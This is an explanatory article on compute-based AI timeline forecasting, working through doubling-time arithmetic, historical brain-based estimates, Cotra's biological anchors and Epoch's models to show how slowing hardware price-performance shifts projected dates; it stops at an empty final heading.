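# Compute Doublings and AI Timelines When Hardware Price-Performance Slows

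## The calculation and its terms

Compute-based forecasting estimates when developers could build an artificial intelligence (AI) system with a given ability. The forecaster estimates how much computation the system would need, compares that with what a developer can afford today, and calculates how many years of growth would close the gap. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote up an early version in 1974, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). For decades afterwards, forecasters expected nearly all the growth to come from falling computer hardware prices. If those prices start to fall more slowly, a date based on that trend moves later, by an amount that depends on what else is growing.

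Suppose a system needs N times more computation than anyone can buy today. If budgets and the system's computing needs stay fixed, and the computation a dollar buys doubles every T years, the wait is log₂(N) × T years. A thousandfold shortfall requires just under ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024), which would take about 20 years at one doubling every two years, or about 40 at one every four years. The shortfall and doubling times in this example are assumed. In practice, developers have also raised budgets and found ways to do the same job with less computation.

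### Counting computation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips.

For a sense of scale, AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, trained for five to six days on two graphics cards (GPUs). OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) takes each card's rated speed as 1.58 trillion FLOP/s and assumes that the run achieved a third of it. Two cards over five and a half days then come to about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Counting the operations in the network directly gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷. The two estimates are close, although the researchers expected the first method to be off by a factor of two occasionally.

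Price-performance is computing performance per inflation-adjusted dollar. At an assumed round price of $500 each, those cards provided about 3.2 billion FLOP/s per dollar.

Forecasters count growth in doublings or in orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or 3.32 doublings. A quantity that triples every year doubles log₂(3), or 1.58, times a year, so its doubling time is about seven and a half months.

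Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 and, if the requirement falls threefold a year, would take about 1,000 in 2024. The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), whose central estimate is that the requirement halves every 8.4 months, or falls 2.7-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

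Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since some base year. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated that the effective compute of the largest training runs grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. Physical compute grew by a factor of 300,000 (18.2 doublings) and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 25 (4.6 doublings). They considered the algorithmic estimate conservative and declined to say which of the two had mattered more.

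### The identity

Everything in the calculation rests on one product:

**effective compute of a run = dollars spent on chips × FLOP/s per dollar × running time × utilisation × algorithmic efficiency**

For AlexNet, at the assumed card price, the calculation is $1,000 × 3.16 billion FLOP/s per dollar × 475,200 seconds × 0.33 × 1, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The last term is 1 because AlexNet's algorithms are the baseline. If the algorithms were twice as efficient, the same cards running for the same time would deliver about 10¹⁸ effective FLOP, but the number of physical FLOP would not change.

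Only FLOP/s per dollar depends entirely on hardware. The number of dollars depends on how much investors and managers will spend, and the developer chooses the running time. Utilisation, the share of the chips' rated speed that a run achieves, depends partly on memory and the links between chips and partly on the programmers' skill. It cannot exceed 100%, so a developer who starts at 33% can gain at most 1.6 doublings from it. Algorithmic efficiency improves through research. Because the terms multiply, their doublings add, so an extra doubling in one term can make up for a lost doubling in another.

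The product as written treats the chips as a purchase for a single run. Developers normally keep chips for years or rent them, so it is more convenient to use FLOP per dollar over the chip's working life. The research institute Epoch AI did this in a 2023 interactive forecasting model, with a top GPU at $5,000 and 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. The model gives each chip a life of 1.2/(r + 0.1) years, where r is the yearly growth in chip speed. At 30% growth owners replace a chip after three years, and at zero growth they keep it for twelve. If growth fell from 30% to zero, each chip would therefore work four times as long, a one-time gain of two doublings in lifetime FLOP per dollar. This gives some help to a company that runs chips continuously, but not to one that wants a single enormous run this year. The formula also counts only the purchase price and leaves out the cost of electricity over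 those twelve years.

### Moore's law is a different quantity

Moore's law strictly concerns the number of transistors that manufacturers can fit on a chip of a given size, though people often use the name for the falling price of computing. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted in 1965 that this density was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom recounts this history in the notes to *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where he complains that it is unclear exactly what the law says. He proposed redefining it as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar.

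The two quantities had moved together for decades, so few people separated them, but they can diverge. If a new generation of chips holds twice as many transistors and costs twice as much to make, Moore's law holds but a dollar buys no more transistors than before. Designers can also get more computation out of the same manufacturing process. Epoch AI cites Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, a chip specialised for neural networks, which ran 15 to 30 times faster than contemporary GPUs without such a design. Such gains are limited, and Epoch's model caps further ones at 250-fold, or about eight doublings.

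In a postscript of 2000, Bostrom gave another reason why the two could diverge. IBM was then building a supercomputer, Blue Gene, that would get its speed from a very large number of processors working in parallel rather than from dramatically faster ones. He wrote that the relevant figure for guessing when advanced AI might arrive is how much computing power a sum such as $100 million buys. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil likewise preferred speed per unit cost to transistor counts, partly because it also reflects improvements in computer design.

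### The first forecasts from hardware

Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom all used the human brain to estimate how much computing power an intelligent machine would need. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, which he estimated performs about a million detections of edges and movement ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

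Bostrom took 10¹⁴ operations per second as his lower estimate. For his upper estimate, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections per neuron, 100 signals per second along each connection, and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, and he extrapolated from that speed using doubling times of 12 and 18 months.

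| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Multiple of the 1997 machine | Doublings needed | Bostrom's date, 12-month doubling | Bostrom's date, 18-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 67 | 6.1 | 2004 | 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ | 67,000 | 16.0 | 2015 | 2024 |

Without rounding, the calculation gives the beginnings of 2004, 2007, 2014 and 2022, so his dates are up to two years late, presumably because he rounded. That error hardly matters because the brain estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, which shifts the date by 10 years at the faster rate and 15 at the slower.

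Hardware reached the lower estimate on time. Bostrom recorded in another postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second by October 2005, but he saw no accompanying dramatic breakthrough in general AI. His dates were for hardware only. He had separately made what he called a wild guess that neuroscience would need until about 2012 to supply the principles for the software. In 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

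In his version of the calculation, Kurzweil estimated when enough computing power to match the brain would become cheap. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he halved the requirement but kept the date. He thought such revisions mattered little because even an error of several orders of magnitude would move the date by relatively few years. This is true at the rates he assumed. He believed that price-performance was doubling every year by 2001 and that the rate was itself rising. A tenfold error moves the date by 3.3 years if price-performance doubles every year, but by 13 years if it doubles every four years. Slower hardware progress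 therefore makes these forecasts more uncertain as well as later.

### Why price did all the work

Moravec knew that assuming a bigger budget would have given him an earlier date. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's computing power. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason to use one to imitate a person when people were plentiful and cheap. He argued that a humanlike machine would make economic sense once its "brain" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. With the budget fixed at $1,000, the date depended only on how fast the price of computing fell.

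The field's history supported this. Between 1960 and 1990 general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold, yet the power available to an individual AI program stayed near one million instructions per second because budgets per project shrank about as fast as computers improved. Machines costing millions of dollars gave way to $100,000 minicomputers, then to $10,000 workstations, and by 1990 a $1,000 personal computer offered the same speed. Extrapolating from price-performance alone would therefore have greatly overestimated the growth in computing behind AI research over those thirty years. Chess was the exception because computer companies sponsored it for the publicity. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion with special-purpose hardware that Moravec rated at 3 million times the 1960–1990 level.

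His own forecasts show how much the predicted date depends on the assumed budget. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, in 1974 he put the brain at 10¹² operations per second and thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could match it in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he was assuming a supercomputer and predicting about 20 years. In the mid-1980s he predicted that a $10,000 machine would match the brain by 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s that a $1,000 machine would do so by about 2030. Across these forecasts, his estimate for the brain rose a hundredfold, or 6.6 doublings, while the assumed budget fell by a factor of more than a million, or over 20 halvings.

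Bostrom left money out for a different reason. The US government had ordered a $94 million machine twice as fast as the record holder, and he concluded that even massive extra funding would buy very little in the short term. But in a March 1998 commentary, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies hosts, the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whether giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing all the rest could greatly speed up progress.

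### Spending and algorithms enter the sum

Something like Hanson's suggestion happened after 2012, though without the firing he proposed. OpenAI found that the compute used in notable training runs doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, and every 3.4 months after that. Better chips contributed, but the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

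The 3.4-month figure came from only 15 systems, and later estimates are longer. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 systems and found a doubling time of 21.3 months up to 2010. After 2010 it was 5.7 months for ordinary models and, from late 2015, 9.9 months for very large ones, though the last figure is uncertain because it rests on just 16 models. The larger sample still shows the break in the trend. If price-performance doubled every two years throughout (an assumption, to show the proportions), it accounted for a little under a quarter of the post-2010 doublings for ordinary models and about two-fifths for the very large ones. The rest came from larger budgets, longer runs and better use of the chips.

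AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the "singularity", his term for a rupture in human history brought on by machine intelligence, by multiplying price-performance by the world's yearly spending on computing. Later forecasts added algorithmic progress. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, as Epoch AI summarizes it, treats falling prices, willingness to spend and algorithmic progress as separate trends. Epoch's own 2023 model comes down to checking, for each year, whether investment × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic progress exceeds the requirement. This check is meaningful only if the requirement is stated for the algorithms of the year from which algorithmic progress is measured.

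The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) places itself in this tradition and judges that the early price-based predictions hold up surprisingly well against what contemporaries would probably have said. That standard is generous and rests largely on guesses about contemporaries' views, and by the paper's own account, Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010. The model still tracks growth in training compute, but in most of its simulations software accounts for more than half of the progress.

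## Compute in hand and compute required

In the formula log₂(N) × T, the shortfall N is the estimated training compute that some capability requires, divided by the estimated training compute that developers have now. The estimate of current compute is uncertain by a few doublings, while published estimates of the requirement differ by more than forty doublings. The choice of requirement therefore usually affects the result far more than any refinement of the current figure.

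### The largest known training runs

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a published compute estimate, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. Its predecessor, Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 2.3 doublings a year.

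Epoch AI based its Grok 4 figure largely on xAI's public statements, which it calls often vague. It started from what xAI had disclosed about Grok 3, made assumptions about how much the company had scaled up, and estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million hours on H100 chips. At rental prices of around $2 an hour, that costs about $490 million. Dividing the FLOP by the chip-hours gives 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, a little over a quarter of the H100's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so the two figures are at least consistent.

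Each estimate in the database carries a confidence label. Epoch AI considers a "confident" figure accurate to within a factor of 3, a "likely" one to within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one to within a factor of 30. These margins are 1.6, 3.3 and 4.9 doublings on each side.

Developers of closed models disclose little, so Epoch sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. It plots scores against training compute for models where it knows both, then finds the compute that would explain the closed model's scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Individual figures can change by more than that. Epoch's mid-2025 list put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while *Power & grid demand*, a third-party page with a June 2026 copy of Epoch's data, gives about 4 × 10²⁶, which is 2.6 doublings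 higher.

Neither Epoch AI nor the developers appear to have published a compute figure for the closed flagship models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch's *Data Insights*, a series of short findings, also did not report a new largest run in the autumn of 2026. A forum post, *My picture of the present in AI*, guesses 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, assuming that 300 megawatts of chips, enough for about 200,000 H100s, run for three months at 40% utilisation. Vladimir Nesov uses the same total in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* and thinks it probably describes Anthropic's Mythos 5. The two guesses may not be independent. If they are right, the largest run is 1.4 doublings above Grok 4.

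Developers could also train a larger model than they have so far. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) describes a data centre in Memphis with the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s. It could supply all of Grok 4's chip-hours in just over nine days. A 90-day run on the whole site, at Grok 4's speed per chip, would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 3.3 doublings more than Grok 4. SpaceX disclosed in its share-offering document, quoted in Willison (2026), that it was training Grok 5 there, but it also sells capacity at the site to Anthropic. An estimate of when a system becomes possible should start from the largest feasible run, while an extension of the historical trend should start from the largest actual run, because the trend consists of actual runs.

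### Why the largest run can shrink

Each GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. It probably used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

The explanation lies in how developers divide compute between two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. In post-training, developers adjust the model's behavior, for instance by rewarding it for solving problems correctly. Until 2024 they typically used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Then researchers found post-training methods for "reasoning" models that, on Epoch's rough estimate, let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold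 and keep the same performance. In Epoch's round-number example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train now costs $20 million and $2 million. This saves 3.2 doublings of training compute, although the saving varies by benchmark and the estimate rests on limited data.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training a bigger model takes more experiments and more specially prepared data, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments as well as final runs, was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The final run probably shrank even as the project's total compute grew.

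Epoch expected the drop in training compute to be temporary. Developers were scaling up post-training perhaps tenfold every four months, and at that pace it would soon be more than a small share of training compute. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5. That forecast has not been checked publicly because no compute estimate for GPT-6 Astra has appeared.

The largest training run also may not produce the best model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, even though the biggest runs were growing fivefold a year. Some models from the biggest runs, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform rivals trained with less compute. A year without growth in training compute is therefore weak evidence that capabilities have stalled.

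### Requirements drawn from biology

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, which Epoch AI summarizes, is the most detailed attempt to estimate the compute required. She asks how much compute it would take to train a "transformative model" with the algorithms of 2020. Many running copies of such a model would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She uses the human brain as proof that some amount of compute is enough. Because nobody knows what counts as "training" a brain, she gives six estimates, which she calls anchors.

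The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, initially estimated at about 10²⁷ FLOP. Cotra raises the median to 10²⁸, partly because engineered devices are generally less efficient than their natural counterparts. She also does so because the lower figure would have made it quite likely that a training run the size of the one for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, could produce a transformative model. She gives this anchor only 5% of the weight.

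At the other extreme, the evolution anchor counts the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumes that about 10²¹ creatures are alive at any time, each computing on average as fast as a nematode worm, and gets a median of 10⁴¹ FLOP. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky refers to another count of 10⁴³ FLOP, which is 6.6 doublings higher.

Three neural-network anchors lie between these and carry 65% of the weight. Cotra assumes that the model must do about as much computation as a brain for each "subjective second", the time a human would need to take in the same data (for text, three or four words). She then estimates how many subjective seconds of training the model needs, based on its size and its effective horizon length, which is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. Predicting the next word gives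 feedback almost at once, while running a long project might not give any for months. Cotra considers horizons from one subjective second to a billion, a range of 30 doublings, and names horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty. Her median estimates are about 10³² FLOP for short horizons, 3 × 10³⁴ for medium and 10³⁷ for long.

The genome anchor again uses the brain's processing rate but gives the model only as many parameters, or adjustable numbers, as the human genome has bytes. It also assumes a long horizon, because feedback in evolution arrives slowly. Its median estimate is 10³³ FLOP. Cotra assigns the remaining 10% of her weight to the possibility that all the anchors are far too low.

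The medians span 13 orders of magnitude, or 43 doublings, from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor. Counting from the lowest anchor, the cumulative weight reaches half in the medium-horizon anchor, but 30% of the weight lies on lower anchors and 40% on higher ones or on none.

### Requirements drawn from text and tasks

Epoch's Direct Approach, which its researchers Barnett and Besiroglu set out in 2023, does without the brain. It starts from a measured scaling law for language models:

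**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

Here L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of one). N is the model's number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss due to the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove, so the other two terms are the model's error.

The smaller that error, the more text a judge must read to tell the model's writing from a human expert's. If a judge can read a whole scientific paper without being able to tell, the model can in effect write scientific papers, which Epoch AI considers a strong candidate for a transformative task. Epoch polled its staff on how long the text would have to be and got an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. A typical paper has about 5,600 tokens. The staff also estimated that human judges are slower than a perfect statistical judge by a factor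 of 53, with a 15th to 85th percentile range of 10 to 290.

For example, to pass as human for 5,600 tokens before a judge who is 53 times slower than a perfect judge, a model must pass before the perfect judge for about 105 tokens. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs ln 9, or about 2.2, units of evidence, so the model's error can be at most 2.2/105, or about 0.021, per token. With the central values in Epoch's scaling law and the usual six FLOP per parameter per token, training such a model takes at least about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The inputs here were chosen for illustration, and the result is not Epoch's central estimate.

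The estimated compute requirement is extremely sensitive to the length of the text. At the central values of α (0.34) and β (0.28), the error falls only as the 0.154 power of compute, so each doubling in length adds 6.5 doublings of compute. The staff's 80% interval for length alone therefore gives a range of about 44 doublings in the compute required. The method is more concrete than the biological anchors, but its range of estimates is hardly narrower.

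Epoch then makes two corrections. First, it shifts probability away from low requirements, since training runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI by 2023. Second, it treats the result as a soft upper bound, because developers may find a method that needs less compute than imitating human text. It therefore multiplies the number of orders of magnitude between each requirement and 10²⁵ FLOP by five-sevenths. The second correction alone would lower a requirement of 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP to about 6 × 10²⁸, a reduction of five doublings based on judgement.

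Epoch contrasts its extrapolation with Tom Davidson's 2022 model of AI takeoff, the transition to very powerful AI. Davidson calculates spending and research progress from an explicit model of the economy instead of extending past trends, which affects the estimate of how quickly available compute reaches the amount required. He still has to assume a training requirement, and modeling the economy in more detail does not make that requirement less uncertain.

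A forecaster can also state the requirement as a measured ability instead of a compute total. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Reevaluating AI 2027*, a forum post, sets the target at one work-month and gives the latest measurements as 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 186 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. If a work-month is 160 hours, the target is 7.1 doublings from the first and 5.7 from the second. This range looks much narrower than 43 doublings, partly because it leaves out the hardest question, which is whether a system that can do month-long tasks in a test would be transformative. These are also doublings of task length, so to estimate the effect of slower hardware progress, a forecaster needs to know how many doublings of compute each one requires.

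### Making the two ends match

Cotra's requirements are for 2020 algorithms and Epoch's are for 2023 algorithms, but 5 × 10²⁶ is the physical compute of a 2025 run. Dividing either set of requirements by that figure therefore overstates the gap.

To correct this, the forecaster converts Grok 4's compute into its 2020 equivalent. At the 8.4-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimate, efficiency doubles 7.1 times in five years, so Grok 4's compute is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. The table applies this correction to Cotra's medians, assuming a constant rate. At the ends of the confidence interval for that rate, the correction would be 4.2 or 13.3 doublings.

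| Anchor | Median requirement, 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Cotra's weight | Doublings above Grok 4, uncorrected | Doublings above Grok 4, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 4.3 | −2.8 |
| Short horizon | 10³² | 15% | 17.6 | 10.5 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 20.9 | 13.8 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 25.8 | 18.7 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | 34.2 | 27.1 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 47.5 | 40.4 |

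The negative entry means that, on these assumptions, Grok 4 had already exceeded the lifetime anchor.

The opposite mistake is to apply the correction twice. Algorithmic progress can be counted as more compute in hand or as less compute required, but not both. Someone who adds 7.1 doublings to Grok 4's compute and also subtracts 7.1 from the medium-horizon requirement will find a gap of 11.6 doublings instead of 18.7. A forecaster who projects growth in effective compute makes the same mistake by adding a separate term for better algorithms, because effective compute already includes them.

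A less obvious form of double counting comes from estimating training compute from test scores. A recent model scores higher partly because its algorithms are better, so the estimate includes some algorithmic progress as if it were extra FLOP. Epoch therefore declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute this way. Multiplying such an estimate by algorithmic progress counts part of the gain twice.

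People also confuse the compute needed to train a system with the compute needed to run it. Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second and Bostrom's 10¹⁷ are speeds at which a machine could run a brain-like program once someone had one. A training requirement is a total number of operations, so a forecaster who starts from a speed also has to assume how long training lasts. Grok 4's training compute, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would run a system at Bostrom's speed for about 160 years, which may or may not be enough to train it.

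### Whether biology constrains engineering

Yudkowsky rejects the whole exercise because, he argues, engineers and evolution use resources so differently that the amount one consumed is no guide to what the other will need. Holden Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes this argument at length. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts. Yudkowsky thinks Moravec made this kind of mistake with the computation in one brain, and that anyone who counts the computation in evolution repeats it. He expects the first successful design to come by a route for which Cotra's parameters may not be defined.

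Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, the funder where Cotra worked, replies that the anchors are meant to set a bound. If a brute-force method would work at some price, somebody will probably have used it or a cheaper method by the time developers can afford it. Cotra had made the same argument in her report. She expected her model to overestimate the chances in the near term, when data or regulation might hold developers back, and to underestimate them in the long term, when researchers would probably have found a different path. Karnofsky would take a forecast based on the brain's 20 watts seriously if AI improved steadily with power use, machines were just reaching the brain's level, and no better measure existed. He thinks computation comes much closer to meeting those conditions.

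A bound holds only if the brute-force method works at all, and Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagree about whether it would. Yudkowsky suspected that the exact architecture of GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at a level not far above GPT-3's. Karnofsky thought that something close to it was a strong contender. Progress since then somewhat favours Karnofsky's view, but it doesn't settle the question because developers changed their methods as they scaled up, most obviously in post-training.

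A commenter on the reply, defending Yudkowsky, accepted that a full simulation of evolution would give an upper bound but thought it too large to help with dates. Karnofsky answered that even the evolution anchor implied roughly a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. Both points seem right. The bound rules out some very late dates, at least for people who accept the growth assumptions, but it is little help in estimating how much earlier transformative AI might arrive. If the anchors are upper bounds, slower declines in hardware prices delay the latest date they imply, but may delay the actual date by less.

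### Whether compute is the bottleneck

Cotra concentrated on compute because researchers had proposed many of the algorithms behind deep learning decades before there was enough compute to make them work well. Another commenter under Karnofsky's post objected that data could be the tighter limit. GPT-3 had a convenient training task, predicting the next word, and a vast supply of text, but harder abilities may need training environments that nobody knows how to build.

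One answer in that discussion was that developers can buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on a training run could spend another $1 billion to employ 2,000 professionals for five years, at $100,000 a year each, to collect data and build environments. The objector suspected that data looks easy to buy only because of selection bias, since developers have so far worked on tasks where it is. Cotra's 10% allowance for requirements beyond all her anchors covers some of this risk, but it doesn't include an estimate of how long a shortage might last.

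Later evidence gives the objection some weight. Epoch lists scarce post-training data among the reasons GPT-5 was not larger, along with time and experiment compute. Nesov calculates that a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 would need about 4.5 times more unique text than exists, and that a run eleven times larger in 2031 would need about 15 times more than exists. He expects developers to cope by repeating data and making models bigger, which would lose some efficiency. The illustrative Direct Approach run of 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP would need roughly 2 × 10¹⁶ tokens. If suitable data runs short before compute does, cheaper or more expensive chips will shift the date by less than the compute gap implies.

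## From a gap to doublings and years

Once the compute required and the compute in hand refer to the same algorithms, log₂(N) × T gives the wait if only one factor is growing. If several are growing, a forecaster converts each yearly growth factor to doublings per year, adds them, and divides D, the number of doublings in the gap, by the sum. With yearly growth factors g₁, g₂ and so on, the formula becomes:

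**years = log₂(required / available) / (log₂ g₁ + log₂ g₂ + …)**

A quantity that grows 1.4-fold a year adds log₂(1.4), or 0.49, doublings a year and so doubles every 2.06 years. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) uses an equivalent formula for the years needed to close the gap, log_R(H/C), where H is the requirement, C is what is available and R is the yearly growth factor. If several quantities grow, R is the product of their growth factors. Adding the percentages instead understates growth. Rates of 40%, 150% and 200% a year add up to 390%, or 4.9-fold growth, but the combined growth is 1.4 × 2.5 × 3 = 10.5-fold.

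### The running example

This example starts with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of available compute, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and assumes that some capability requires 5 × 10³² FLOP with the same algorithms. The requirement is a round number chosen for convenience, but it happens to be about one doubling above Cotra's medium-horizon anchor after correcting for algorithmic progress. Every result below is arithmetic on assumed inputs, not a forecast.

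The gap is a factor of a million, or 19.9 doublings. The table shows how long it takes to close if price-performance grows 1.4-fold a year and if it slows to 1.1-fold. Where growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency is included, spending grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold.

| What grows | Years at 1.4-fold | Years at 1.1-fold | Extra wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance alone | 41 | 145 | 104 |
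| Price-performance and spending | 11.0 | 13.7 | 2.6 |
| Price-performance and algorithms | 9.6 | 11.6 | 1.9 |
| All three | 5.9 | 6.5 | 0.7 |

These rates, which later sections examine, are close to published ones. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10. The example's gap would close in 5.7 years at the unrounded rate, or 6.0 at the rounded one. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use factors of 1.4, 2.8 and 3.57, which would close the gap in 5.2 years. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) gives a spending growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, and using that instead of 2.5 would add about five weeks to the 5.7 years.

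### Why the same slowdown costs a century or eight months

In every row of the table, the slowdown removes the same 0.35 doublings a year. When price-performance is the only source of growth, it provides 0.49 doublings a year, so the slowdown cuts progress by 72% and makes the wait three and a half times as long. With spending and algorithms included, the total is 3.39 doublings a year. Price-performance provides only 14% of that, so the slowdown reduces the total by just 10%.

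If G is the total number of doublings per year before the slowdown and s is the number lost, then:

**extra years = D × s / (G × (G − s))**

G appears twice in the denominator, so when s is small, doubling the total growth rate cuts the delay to about a quarter. This is why people who expect fast growth from other sources care much less about Moore's law than Moravec had reason to.

The delay is short only if the other factors keep growing for the whole period. At 2.5-fold growth a year, spending rises 218-fold in 5.9 years. If Grok 4's chip time cost about $490 million, the final run would cost about $107 billion. With slower hardware, the wait is eight months longer, at 6.5 years. Spending then rises 403-fold, and the final run would cost about $197 billion, nearly twice as much.

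The way a forecaster estimates spending growth can also hide a hardware slowdown. Gundlach and colleagues get their yearly spending growth of 3.57 times by dividing fivefold yearly growth in training compute by 1.4 for hardware. This is a reasonable way to split up past growth. But if a forecaster lowers the hardware figure to 1.1 and repeats the division, spending growth rises to 4.55 times and compute still grows fivefold. Repeating the division amounts to assuming that developers will pay whatever it takes to stay on trend. A forecaster testing the effect of slower hardware should keep spending growth at its original value, or change it for a stated reason.

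### When growth changes partway

If a growth factor changes before the gap closes, the doublings left at that point equal the total gap minus the doublings already completed. Dividing what is left by the new rate, in doublings per year, gives the years needed after the change.

Suppose that spending in the running example stops growing after three years. By then the three factors have produced 10.2 doublings. The remaining 9.8 come from price-performance and algorithms alone, at 2.07 a year, so the total wait is 7.7 years. If price-performance grows only 1.1-fold a year throughout, the wait is 9.3 years. The hardware slowdown adds 1.6 years instead of 0.7 because it leaves more doublings for the period after spending stops growing, when price-performance accounts for a larger share of progress.

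The contrast is greater when algorithmic progress is excluded. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, projects that the computing power of the largest training systems will grow 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2028, or about 2,000-fold in all. If budgets then stop growing and price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase takes another 22 years.

A commenter there preferred to divide the growth into computing power per square millimetre of chip, total chip production, and the share of chips that goes to one training run. He guessed that in the long run computing power per square millimetre would grow 1.2-fold a year and production 1.3-fold, or 1.56-fold together. At that rate the 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years. Either breakdown can work, but a forecaster shouldn't mix terms from both. Extra spending partly buys extra chips, so multiplying spending growth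 by production growth counts some of the same chips twice.

A one-time gain simply reduces the gap. One scenario in the discussion under the post is that chip sellers lose their profit margins, which might make a training system at most 60% cheaper. That would reduce the gap by 1.3 doublings, taking nearly three years off the 22 but less than five months off the running example with all three factors growing. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* considers a much larger gain, from hardware that makes compute a thousand times cheaper than the usual trend would. If compute use kept growing as fast as it was then, this would delay the point at which the largest runs became unaffordable by only three or four years.

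### Rates that decline

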